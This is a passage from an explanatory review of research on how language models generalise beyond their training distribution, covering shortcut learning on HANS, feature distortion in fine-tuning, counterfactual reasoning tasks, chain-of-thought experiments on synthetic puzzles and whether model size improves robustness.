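The researchers attribute the bends to models learning shortcuts first. In inference tasks, for example, a model can raise its ID score by detecting that two sentences share many words, but its OOD score stays flat or falls until it also learns more of the task itself. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on earlier research and the shape of the curves, and the curves don't show which features the models used. HANS does provide evidence about which features models use.

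### Shortcuts and how to remove them

McCoy and colleagues designed HANS around three versions of the word-overlap shortcut:

- The broadest version assumes that a sentence implies any sentence made of the same words.
- A narrower version requires the second sentence to be an unbroken stretch of the first. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not imply "The actor danced".
- The narrowest version requires this stretch to be a complete grammatical unit. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply "The artist slept".

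For each version of the shortcut, the dataset has five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs generated from each template. BERT scored 95% to 99% on pairs where the shortcut works. On pairs where it fails, BERT scored 16% for the broadest version, 4% for the version based on unbroken stretches and 16% for the version based on complete units.

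Of the 261 MNLI training pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule, the broadest shortcut, 133 have a negation in the first sentence that the second one lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a separate rule about negation and keeping the word-overlap rule. That leaves 128 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, or about one in 3,000, that could teach the model not to rely on word overlap.

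BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, as the task required. Earlier tests had shown that the same pretrained model handles subject–verb agreement well, which depends on that distinction. McCoy and colleagues consider it unlikely that fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset erased this ability.

Adding counterexamples to the training data worked well as a remedy for BERT, except on some of the templates that the researchers had left out of that data. The added pairs included some in which a passive first sentence doesn't imply the second, but none in which it does. BERT then scored 0% on pairs in which it does, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive sentence never implies the second one.

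The researchers also tested the retrained BERT on another team's sentences about comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), which use different words from HANS and a construction it lacks. Accuracy rose sharply on the short sentences and modestly on the long ones. Unlike BERT, an older model that ignores word order lost accuracy on MNLI after the additions to its training data, falling from 72.4% to 66.0%.

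Adding counterexamples requires developers to know the shortcut in advance. Yuan and colleagues tested five general-purpose methods on BOSS, and none was reliably better than ordinary fine-tuning. FreeLB, which makes small adversarial changes to the model's internal word representations during training, did best. By the preprint's figures, it raised the score on nine of the 15 OOD sets, though mostly by less than three points. Label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence, and focal loss, which gives more weight to hard examples, made little difference. EDA, which makes random edits to the training sentences, lowered MNLI accuracy from 89.40% to 65.57%. The drop is unsurprising because deleting or swapping a word can change whether one sentence implies another.

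The fifth method was designed specifically to counter shortcuts. It trains the main model alongside a second one that captures a known bias, so that learning the bias does less to reduce the training loss. It performed worst of the five on BOSS, raising the SemEval score by five points but cutting accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.94% to 50.72%.

### Distortion of pretrained features

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model learned in pretraining, even when the training data contain no shortcut. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* by dividing a model into two parts. The feature extractor is the pretrained network, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features. The head is a new final layer that turns the features into an answer, and it usually starts with random weights.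 Ordinary fine-tuning trains both parts at once, while linear probing trains only the head.

Their mathematical model uses the simplest possible network,

f(x) = v · Bx

where x is the input, the matrix B is the feature extractor and the vector v is the head. For one training example (x, y) with squared error, a small step of fine-tuning changes B by an amount proportional to

−(f(x) − y) · v xᵀ

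A new input u has features Bu, and the step changes them in proportion to xᵀu, the overlap between u and the training input x. If u is at right angles to every training input, the overlap is always zero and the features of u never change. Fine-tuning therefore changes features only for inputs that resemble the training data, but the head adjusts to those changed features.

In an invented example that shows the result, inputs have two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂, so the head only has to learn to multiply it by 2. All the training data have x₂ = 0.

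Linear probing finds the head v = 2, and the model is right for every input. If fine-tuning starts instead with a head of 0 and takes very small steps, the head and the weight on x₁ grow together until their product is 2, at about 1.25 and 1.60 respectively. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because nothing in the training data changes it. The correct output is 2 for both the familiar input (1, 0) and the unfamiliar input (0, 1), but the model gives 2 for the first and about 1.25 for the second.

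Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for the simple network. If the pretrained features are good enough and the OOD data include directions absent from the training data, the OOD error of fine-tuning stays above a fixed positive bound throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove it. The bound grows with the distance between the starting head and the ideal one, which suggests training the head alone first and then fine-tuning the whole model. In the invented example, the head would already be 2 when fine-tuning begins, so the training error would be zero and the weights wouldn't change.

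They tested the remedy on ten shifts, all with images:

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning did worse than linear probing on eight of the ten OOD sets. The two exceptions were ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which closely resemble the original test sets. On CIFAR-10.1, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. This fits the theory, which predicts that fine-tuning does worse only when the shift is large.

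The measurements of the features themselves are less clear. In one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The OOD features moved less, as predicted, but still 89% as far as the ID features. In the simple network, the features of a fully unfamiliar input would not move at all, so some of the damage in real networks may have other causes. Training the head first reduced both movements to about a twentieth of their original size.

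Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried the same three methods on text, using RoBERTa-base and MNLI, and got different results. Linear probing did worse than fine-tuning on both ID and OOD data, and training the head first improved only slightly on ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that language tasks are more complex than image classification, so frozen features limit performance. The theory's condition of good features may not have been met, because RoBERTa learned to predict missing words, and a single layer on top of its features may not be enough to determine whether one sentence implies another. This was one model on one task, so the result can't rule out that fine-tuning distorts useful features in other language models.

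Later work on BOSS gives some indirect support to the idea that smaller changes preserve more. *SAFT* (2024) describes a method that updates only the small share of a model's weights that matter most for the new task. In tests with T5 and DeBERTa, it had better OOD scores than ordinary fine-tuning on all five BOSS tasks. On four of them, it also beat LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. These figures may be optimistic because the comparison uses the best OOD performance obtained, and a developer without labelled OOD data could not choose the best setting that way.

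## Prompted models and reasoning on unfamiliar inputs

Prompting can't distort pretrained features as fine-tuning can, and a prompted model beat the fine-tuned one on nine of BOSS's 15 OOD sets. But a prompted model depends on what it learned in pretraining. Many researchers suspect that it mostly learned procedures tied to the common form of each task, and that it will fail on rare forms even if they are no harder. The reference distribution here is the pretraining corpus, which is usually undisclosed. Researchers have therefore compared common and rare versions of the same task, or trained models on data they control.

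### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested language models on 11 tasks, each in its usual version and in a "counterfactual" version that changes one background rule but keeps the method of solution. For example, 27 + 15 is 42 in base 10 but 43 in base 9. In base 9, the second digit from the right counts nines, so 7 + 5 makes one nine and three units, which gives a final digit of 3 and carries a 1. The prompt states the base, so the correct answer to a given prompt never changes, which makes this a covariate shift.

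The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. The second column gives its accuracy when it was prompted to think step by step before answering. Researchers call the steps it writes a chain of thought.

| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, 16 worked examples | Naming the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
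| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

The last column shows results from a check on whether the model understood the instruction. A model that ignored the words "base 9" would fail at addition without necessarily lacking the skill. In the check, the model had to name the number that comes after a given one, which depends on knowing when to carry. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right in base 9, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of its failure at addition.

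Unequal difficulty is a more serious objection, but GPT-4's accuracy followed how common the base was more closely than how hard the sums were. Wu and colleagues concede that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10. However, sums in base 8 have more digits still, and GPT-4 got 82.3% of those right. With and without step-by-step prompting, it did better in both base 8 and base 16, which are common in computing, than in either base 9 or base 11, which are rare.

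Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4% without changing its weights. The model must already have had much of the necessary skill, but the instruction alone did not bring it out. Its accuracy was still more than 11 points lower than in base 10, and the last eight examples had added less than three points.

The researchers also tried longer numbers. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. The researchers take the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, compared with 8,100 pairs of two-digit ones, and GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised most of them. It had more likely learned a procedure for addition that was reliable only in base 10.

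The drop varied widely between tasks. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's accuracy on logic problems fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. Its accuracy at predicting the output of programs fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when an imaginary version of Python counted list positions from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy at judging whether chess openings were legal, where guessing would give 50%, fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when knights and bishops swapped starting squares.

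In one case the altered version was easier. Google's PaLM 2 worked out the coordinates of objects more accurately when north and south were swapped (95% compared with 84%), perhaps because some plotting software measures vertical position from the top down. On most tasks, the models that did best on the usual version also did best on the altered one, so ordinary benchmarks were still a rough guide to performance on unfamiliar variants.

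### How common the task and the answer are

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure familiarity instead of only contrasting a usual rule with an unusual one. They argue that a model trained to predict the next word will keep traces of that training in everything it does. They therefore expect its accuracy to depend on how common the task is in internet text and how probable the input and the correct output are as pieces of text, even when a rule determines a single correct answer.

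Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "cat" becomes "ecv". The researchers found that shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in C4, a public collection of web text. They then told GPT-4 which shift to undo, showed it one example and gave it 100 ordinary sentences to decode. It decoded at least half correctly for each of the three common shifts and less than 3% correctly for each of the other 22.

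The table gives this and other comparisons for GPT-4.

| Common version | Accuracy | Compared with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a shift of 3 | 76% | Undo a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
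| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% | Sort numbers in descending order | 80% |

Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the web has many worked examples of this calculation. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. The last row is a control, because C4 mentions descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4's accuracy differed greatly between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order but hardly at all between ascending and descending order, as the hypothesis predicts.

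GPT-4's accuracy depended on how probable the correct answer was, even when the task stayed the same. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, it scored 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. Many of its errors were fluent sentences more probable than the correct answer. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The probability of the input had a weaker effect. GPT-4 encoded 21% of ordinary sentences and 11% of unlikely ones correctly.

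A preference for likely text probably helps a model read a message full of typos, where the most likely sentence is usually the intended one. It does harm when the user wants an exact answer that looks odd.

How often a cipher shift appears in C4 doesn't fully explain GPT-4's accuracy. A shift of 13 is by far the most common there, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's undisclosed training data may contain a different mix of documents. They chose tasks on which they expected low scores because they needed errors to study, so the drops in accuracy they report are not an estimate of the drop on a typical unusual request.

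Scores can fall even when problems require no rare procedure. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reported that changes that do not affect the solution, such as adding an irrelevant phrase, could cause large drops in scores on school mathematics problems. A model that solves the original problem but fails the altered one already has the method it needs, so its difficulty is working out what is relevant.

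All the GPT-4 results above date from 2023, when the model answered either directly or after a short prompt to think step by step. OpenAI later trained o1 to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up by the team that ran the cipher experiments, found that o1 did substantially better than earlier models on many of the same tests, but that its accuracy still depended on probability in qualitatively the same way. Training for reasoning therefore reduced the problem without removing it, at least in o1, which is now two years old. The 2023 scores are weak evidence of how often current models would fail at base 9 or a shift of 2.

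### Training models on data the researchers control

Comparing common and rare tasks can't establish what a model saw in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, solved this by training models from scratch on artificial puzzles. Each puzzle is a short string of letters followed by the labels of one or more operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model writes the result of each operation before it gives the answer, so the researchers can check every step.

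Their hypothesis is that a chain of thought imitates the chains in the training data, so it should work only to the extent that the test resembles them. They tested three kinds of shift:

- **Task:** the operations, or the way they combine, differ from those in training.
- **Length:** the string is longer or shorter, or the puzzle needs more or fewer steps.
- **Format:** random noise inserts, deletes or replaces parts of the puzzle.

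The models solved every puzzle that used a familiar combination of operations. But after training on F1–F1, F1–F2 and F2–F1, a model solved only 0.01% of F2–F2 puzzles, and those only by coincidence. Both operations turn ANAN into NANA, for example, so a model can apply the wrong one and still be correct. The two operations give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.006%.

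In one failure, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. Its first step, UHFC, was correct. The second F1 should have turned this back into HUSP, but the model applied F2, as it had in training, and answered HFCU.

Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained only on four-letter strings got no three-letter or five-letter string right, and they tended to add or drop letters to return to the familiar length. They did better when the researchers packed the training text into segments so that the models saw a range of lengths.

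Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned two pretrained models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, on the puzzles. The table gives the percentage of responses that exactly matched the correct steps and answer.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combination | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| One familiar and one new operation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
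| New operations only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One step, after training on two | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Three steps, after training on two | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| 5% noise | 32.30 | 9.96 |
| 30% noise | 1.09 | 0.22 |

"Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?" concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The results show that a model can produce perfect chains of reasoning on familiar puzzles without having learned a general method, but it is much less clear how far this extends to reasoning in ordinary use.

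The two rows with new operations are the least informative, although they look the most dramatic. A puzzle identifies an operation only by its label, so a model that was not trained on F2 has no way to determine what F2 does, and a person would fail too. Some of the noise also removes information by replacing letters that nobody can then recover.

The new combinations are a fairer test because the model has seen both operations, but the training data contain a perfect shortcut. In the set with F1–F1, F1–F2 and F2–F1, the second operation is always F1 when the first is F2. A model that ignores the second label in those cases makes no training errors on them, but it fails on F2–F2, the combination used in the test. This training set has no counterexamples to its shortcut, whereas MNLI had at least a few to the word-overlap shortcut. Even so, both labels appear in both positions, and a person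 would probably assume that each label always means the same thing, a simpler rule that the models did not learn.

The fine-tuning may have made the failure worse. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples of a very narrow kind. So much repetition could teach a model to produce one fixed pattern even if it could have handled others before. The pretrained models gave random answers to the unexplained puzzles, so their scores before fine-tuning are not a useful baseline. A prompt that explained F1 and F2 in plain English would have tested a different and more common use of a language model.

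The models trained from scratch could generally handle a new combination after being fine-tuned on a tiny portion of the unseen data, a ratio of about 0.00015. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But a model that learns a combination from so few examples probably had most of the necessary parts already, much as GPT-4 did with base 9, so the result is compatible with both views.

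Scoring by exact match can also make a model look worse than it is. Models trained on F1–F2 answered every F2–F1 puzzle correctly, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. But they wrote the steps in the trained order, so they scored 0% on the full response. The score is a fair measure of whether the steps follow the instructions, but not of whether the final answer is correct, which is all some users need.

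This problem doesn't explain the result on F2–F2, where the researchers scored the answers separately and still found only 0.01% correct. They also report more lenient measures, including edit distance, which reflects how many symbols would have to change to make the response correct. On new combinations, the edit distance was 0.23 for Llama 3 and 0.17 for Qwen3, where 0 is a perfect match. Much of each response was therefore right, but each puzzle has only one correct answer, so being partly right counts for little.

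In the experiments from scratch, models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights failed in similar ways, so Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the data and not to size. All of these models, and the two fine-tuned ones, are small compared with frontier models. The experiments also concern a skill that the model learned only from the puzzles, so they can't show what a much larger model would do with an unfamiliar task that its prompt explains.

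They support their view with a mathematical bound:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R_test is the expected loss on the test distribution, R_train is the average loss on n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no examples in common. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ.

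The bound guarantees a low test loss when the distributions are close, but it doesn't imply a high loss when they are far apart. If the training data has no F2–F2 puzzles and the test has only those, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. The loss can't exceed B, so the bound allows any outcome from perfect generalisation to complete failure, and the evidence for brittleness comes from the experiments instead.

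### New chains made of familiar steps

Total variation distance counts a whole puzzle as either seen or unseen, even when an unseen puzzle consists entirely of steps that the model knows. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) base their theory on such cases in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. Suppose a model has learned to translate English into French and French into German, but has seen no translation from English into German. The complete task is OOD, but each step is in-distribution if the model writes out the French first.

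For a chain of T steps with k tokens each, they prove that

R_final ≤ (B · k / ln 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

where R_final is the expected loss on the final answer, B is again the largest possible loss, and R_i is the expected loss on step i when everything before it is correct.

The proof is based on the first error in the chain. If the final answer is wrong, the model must have chosen a wrong token at some step. Everything before the first wrong token was correct, so R_i covers this situation. The model always chooses the token to which it assigns the highest probability, so it must have given the correct token a probability of at most one half. The loss on that token is then at least ln 2, which adds at least ln 2 / k to the average over the step's k tokens. The final penalty for the error is at most B, and dividing B by ln 2 / k gives the factor in front of the sum.

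The factor doesn't depend on the number of steps, but the sum of the step losses usually grows as steps are added. The bound is also informative only when this sum is small. For steps of 20 tokens, it rules out the worst possible result only if the sum is less than about 0.035. A model that has mastered the individual steps can still meet this condition, even if it has never seen the complete chain.

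Liang and colleagues also ask how much training data a long chain needs. Because the same model performs every step, examples of one step can help with the others. The part of the bound that comes from limited data therefore grows with √(T/n), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of examples per step. A chain four times as long needs four times as many examples per step to keep this part constant. Analysing each step separately would give T/√n and require sixteen times as many. They also construct a case in which the error grows as √(T/n), so a better proof could not remove that dependence in general.

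All this assumes that the steps themselves are familiar. If they come from a shifted distribution, the bound gains a term for every step, equal to the most the shift could change the loss of any model in the class under study.

To test the theory, they fine-tuned Qwen3 4B to apply five operations to sequences of Greek letters. The operations reverse the sequence, swap letters in fixed pairs, double each letter, remove consecutive duplicates, or move the first letter to the end. In the full chain-of-thought format, the model writes down the current sequence and the remaining operations after each step. Each test had 500 new problems.

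| Training examples | Chain of thought | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 91.80 | 63.13 | 36.27 | 22.27 |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99.33 | 95.73 | 88.87 | 79.27 |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100.00 | 97.87 | 94.00 | 90.40 |
| 3 steps | No | 75.87 | 30.20 | 11.00 | 5.13 |

A model trained on three-step chains solved 79.27% of nine-step problems, compared with 5.13% when it was trained to give only the final answer. It also solved problems with some new combinations of operations. When one operation appeared only in single-step training examples, accuracy on nine-step problems was between 66.73% and 87.13%, depending on the operation.

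Performance still fell with length, and by more than independent errors would explain. If each step had the same chance of success, 99.33% at three steps would imply about 98% at nine. The actual score was almost 19 points lower, so the steps in long chains must have been less reliable. One likely reason is that some of their inputs were unlike the training data. Three-step training chains never include a list of eight remaining operations, and repeated doubling can make the sequence much longer than any used in training.

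Removing the remaining operations and the current input from the intermediate steps also lowered average accuracy at seven steps, from 85.37% to 67.56%. This fits the theory, which requires each step to contain all the information that the next one needs.

These results seem to contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, whose Qwen3 14B scored 0.26% on three-step puzzles after training on two-step ones. Both experiments use models from the same family and simple string operations, but Liang and colleagues used five operations instead of two, in varied orders. Their three-step training set had only about 1,700 examples, which the model saw three times, and they used LoRA instead of changing the original weights. Any of these differences could matter, and neither study varied them one at a time. The fuller record of each step is probably not the main cause, since the model without it still solved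 about two thirds of the seven-step problems.

The experiments show that fine-tuned models can extend short chains to longer ones, so chain-of-thought reasoning isn't always limited to complete patterns from the training data. But the models can also fail completely on a combination that looks trivial if the training data never require them to treat the steps as separate.

### Mathematics problems under a mild shift

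Liang and colleagues also tested their ideas on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 3B on 30,000 examples from MetaMathQA, a larger set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. To create a distribution shift, they chose training examples that differed from GSM8K according to one of three indicators.

- Topic shift is the number of an example's keywords that are missing from GSM8K's 20 most common ones, divided by the number of distinct keywords in the two lists together.
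- Complexity shift is the difference between an example's number of steps and GSM8K's average, measured in standard deviations.
- Answer-scale shift is 1 minus the share of GSM8K answers in the same size range as the example's answer.

With randomly chosen training examples, Llama 2 scored 39.14% on GSM8K. With shifted examples, it scored between 36.57% and 38.74%. Qwen2.5 scored 79.23% with random examples and between 78.60% and 79.53% with shifted ones.

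The small drops are encouraging, but the shifts were probably small too. The researchers describe MetaMathQA and GSM8K as members of the same family. The indicators measure surface features, and their values can be hard to interpret. An example with five keywords, none of them among GSM8K's 20, has a topic shift of only 5/25, or 0.2, even though its topic is very different. None of the indicators measures whether a problem needs an unfamiliar method, which is what made base 9 difficult.

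Qwen2.5 also scored 64.44% before any of this fine-tuning, so it had learned most of the skill elsewhere. Fine-tuning it on final answers without the steps lowered its score to 19.41%, probably because it stopped writing the steps out. This is direct evidence that narrow fine-tuning can hide an ability a model already had, and a reason to be cautious about applying the letter-puzzle results to pretrained models.

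### Games designed to be unfamiliar

Researchers also test frontier models on tasks designed to be unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all the games, but frontier models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Later models may do much better.

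A large rise in the score would show that language models can learn tasks of this kind. It would be much weaker evidence about OOD generalisation, because the training data can change from one model to the next.

The games used for scoring are not public, so developers can't train on them. But once developers know what the benchmark looks like, they can build thousands of similar games and train on those. The hidden games would then be closer to the training distribution than they were when the benchmark came out, so scores could rise without better generalisation to unfamiliar inputs.

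If a developer doesn't disclose its training data, outsiders can't tell how much of an improvement came from training on similar games and how much from a more general ability to explore and learn. The developer could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes similar games, then comparing their scores on the hidden games.

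## Whether larger models generalise better

"Larger models generalise better" can mean that they have higher OOD accuracy, smaller ID–OOD gaps or higher effective robustness. Researchers use "robust" for all three, so they sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same results. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) cites Hendrycks and colleagues for the finding that larger models consistently do better on OOD data. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) cites the same study for the claim that size does not affect robustness. In that study, BERT Large usually had higher OOD scores than BERT Base, but its ID–OOD gaps were no smaller.

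The slope of the trend determines whether the gap between ID and OOD accuracy narrows or widens as models improve. On the invented trend used earlier, OOD = 1.2 × ID − 36, a larger model that scores 90% ID instead of 80% has a gap of 18 points instead of 20. On a flatter trend, OOD = 0.8 × ID − 4, the same improvement widens the gap from 20 points to 22. In both cases the larger model has higher OOD accuracy and an effective robustness of zero.

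In most experiments, larger models have higher OOD accuracy. The gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy shrinks with size in some experiments and grows in others, and the best-controlled comparisons suggest that size alone has little effect on effective robustness.

### Question answering under 15 shifts

Awadalla and colleagues tested more than 350 question-answering models, with 11 million to 175 billion weights. Their ID test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Their 15 OOD datasets included questions about New York Times articles, Reddit posts, Amazon reviews, medical articles and English exams from China. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one. They fitted the trend line to models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD's training data.

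Nearly every model scored lower on the OOD sets than on SQuAD, and fine-tuned models with different architectures fell on the same line. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers looked only at fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, because the versions within each family share an architecture and a pretraining corpus. Among these models, effective robustness was not strongly correlated with the number of weights. Larger fine-tuned models therefore did better on the OOD sets by roughly the amount their SQuAD scores predicted, as with the image classifiers that Miller and colleagues trained.

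That amount varied between datasets. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with search results, an improvement on SQuAD brought only a small gain, less than on the other shifts. On DROP, whose questions require reasoning such as arithmetic, scores rose quickly once a fine-tuned model passed about 70 on SQuAD.

How the researchers adapted a model to the task mattered more than its size. Models given zero, one or four examples in the prompt were well above the trend for fine-tuned models. However, the best model with examples in the prompt only matched the OOD score of the best fine-tuned model. Its effective robustness was higher because it scored more than ten points lower on SQuAD, which made the gap between its two scores smaller.

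The prompted models had no fine-tuning on SQuAD, so some of that robustness may come from the choice of ID test, as it did for the image models that Shi and colleagues compared. Consistent with this explanation, when Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 SQuAD examples instead of 16, the SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell.

Size could still help indirectly, by making a model good enough to use without fine-tuning. On SearchQA, most prompted models had no advantage over fine-tuned ones. The exceptions were two of the larger models, GPT-J with 6 billion weights and Meta's OPT with 175 billion. Among the models fine-tuned on only a few examples, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B were unusually robust. They were the only ones with more than a billion weights, but they also had a different architecture from the others, so the researchers could not tell whether size or architecture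 was responsible.

### Film reviews with meaningless labels

A small experiment in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), a paper mainly by researchers at Google, gives much stronger support to the idea that size helps. The team prompted models with 32 film reviews labelled "foo" and "bar" instead of "negative" and "positive", so the models had to work out from the examples which kind of review each label stood for.

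The team then took the examples from one dataset and the test reviews from another, using SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. They tested four of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, listed here from smallest to largest. The scores are percentages of 100 test reviews.

| Examples in prompt → test reviews | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → SST-2 (ID) | 80 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
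| SST-2 → Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 63 | 90 | 93 |
| Rotten Tomatoes → SST-2 | 44 | 61 | 90 | 92 |

The first and last rows use the same test set, so the difference between them comes from the examples in the prompt, not from harder test reviews. That difference is 36 points for the smallest model and one point for the largest. The two middle models are three points apart on the ID test but 29 points apart in the last row. Four models are too few to fit a trend. Still, a three-point difference in ID accuracy would rarely predict a 29-point difference in OOD accuracy, so the larger models probably had higher effective robustness as well as smaller gaps.

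With 100 test reviews, the margin of error for a score near 50% is about ten points either way. The smallest model's OOD answers could therefore be guesses, but the drops of 26 to 36 points for the two smallest models are too large to be noise. OpenAI had not published the sizes of these models, so the team assumed their order by size.

It is less clear what kind of shift made the small models fail. Both datasets contain short extracts from film reviews, and SST-2's sentences come from the Rotten Tomatoes collection. The small models may have failed because of a superficial difference such as length or formatting. That would still be a failure to generalise, but only weak evidence about how the models handle a change of subject or genre.

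In another test with meaningless labels, the Google team replaced a growing share of the words in each prompt. Smaller models generally did no better than guessing once 25% to 50% of the words had changed, while larger models usually reached that point at 75% to 100%. The models included three sizes of PaLM trained on the same data, so size is a more likely explanation for the difference here than in the comparison of OpenAI's models.

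### Pretraining data and the shape of the trend

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied whether size changes the relation between a model's performance on one body of text and its performance on another. They measured loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct text. Across their models, the losses on two datasets x and y followed a curve of the form

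L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x and L_y are the model's losses on the two datasets, and E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models pretrained on a given corpus could reach. K and κ are fitted to the data. Two models on the same curve with the same loss on x also have the same loss on y, which is the equivalent of having the same effective robustness.

The researchers changed one feature of the models at a time and fitted a new curve each time. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The area between the original curve and each new one shows how much that change mattered.

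| What changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.22 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 0.02 |
| Length of text the model reads at once | 0.02 |
| Method of splitting text into tokens | 0.01 |

Two Llama models of the same size, 417 million weights, show the effect of the data. The researchers trained one on C4 and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. After about 8 billion tokens, both had an average loss of 3.58 on five general collections of text. On five benchmarks, however, the C4 model had an average loss of 4.78 and the FineWeb-Edu model 4.04. The difference was largest on MMLU, where their losses were 5.33 and 2.24.

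A larger model trained on the same data usually has lower losses on both datasets, so it moves along the curve. Training on different data can put a model of any size on a better or worse curve. This is consistent with RoBERTa having smaller gaps than BERT Large.

The models in that comparison had between 59 million and 420 million weights, so the evidence on size covers a narrow range. Mayilvahanan and colleagues consider it unlikely that much larger models would behave differently, but they did not test any for this purpose. They also lacked matched ID and OOD datasets, so they compared general text with ordinary benchmarks. A predictable loss doesn't guarantee correct answers. One of their models followed the curve on ARC-Challenge, a science exam, but never did better than guessing.

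### Tasks on which larger models did worse

All this concerns how much larger models improve on shifted inputs. On some unusual tasks, larger models have had lower accuracy than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. The best-known evidence comes from a public contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe. The organisers offered prizes for tasks that people find easy but larger models do worse on, and tested 99 entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Eleven entries won a prize. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 or earlier, but the proposed causes are still useful:

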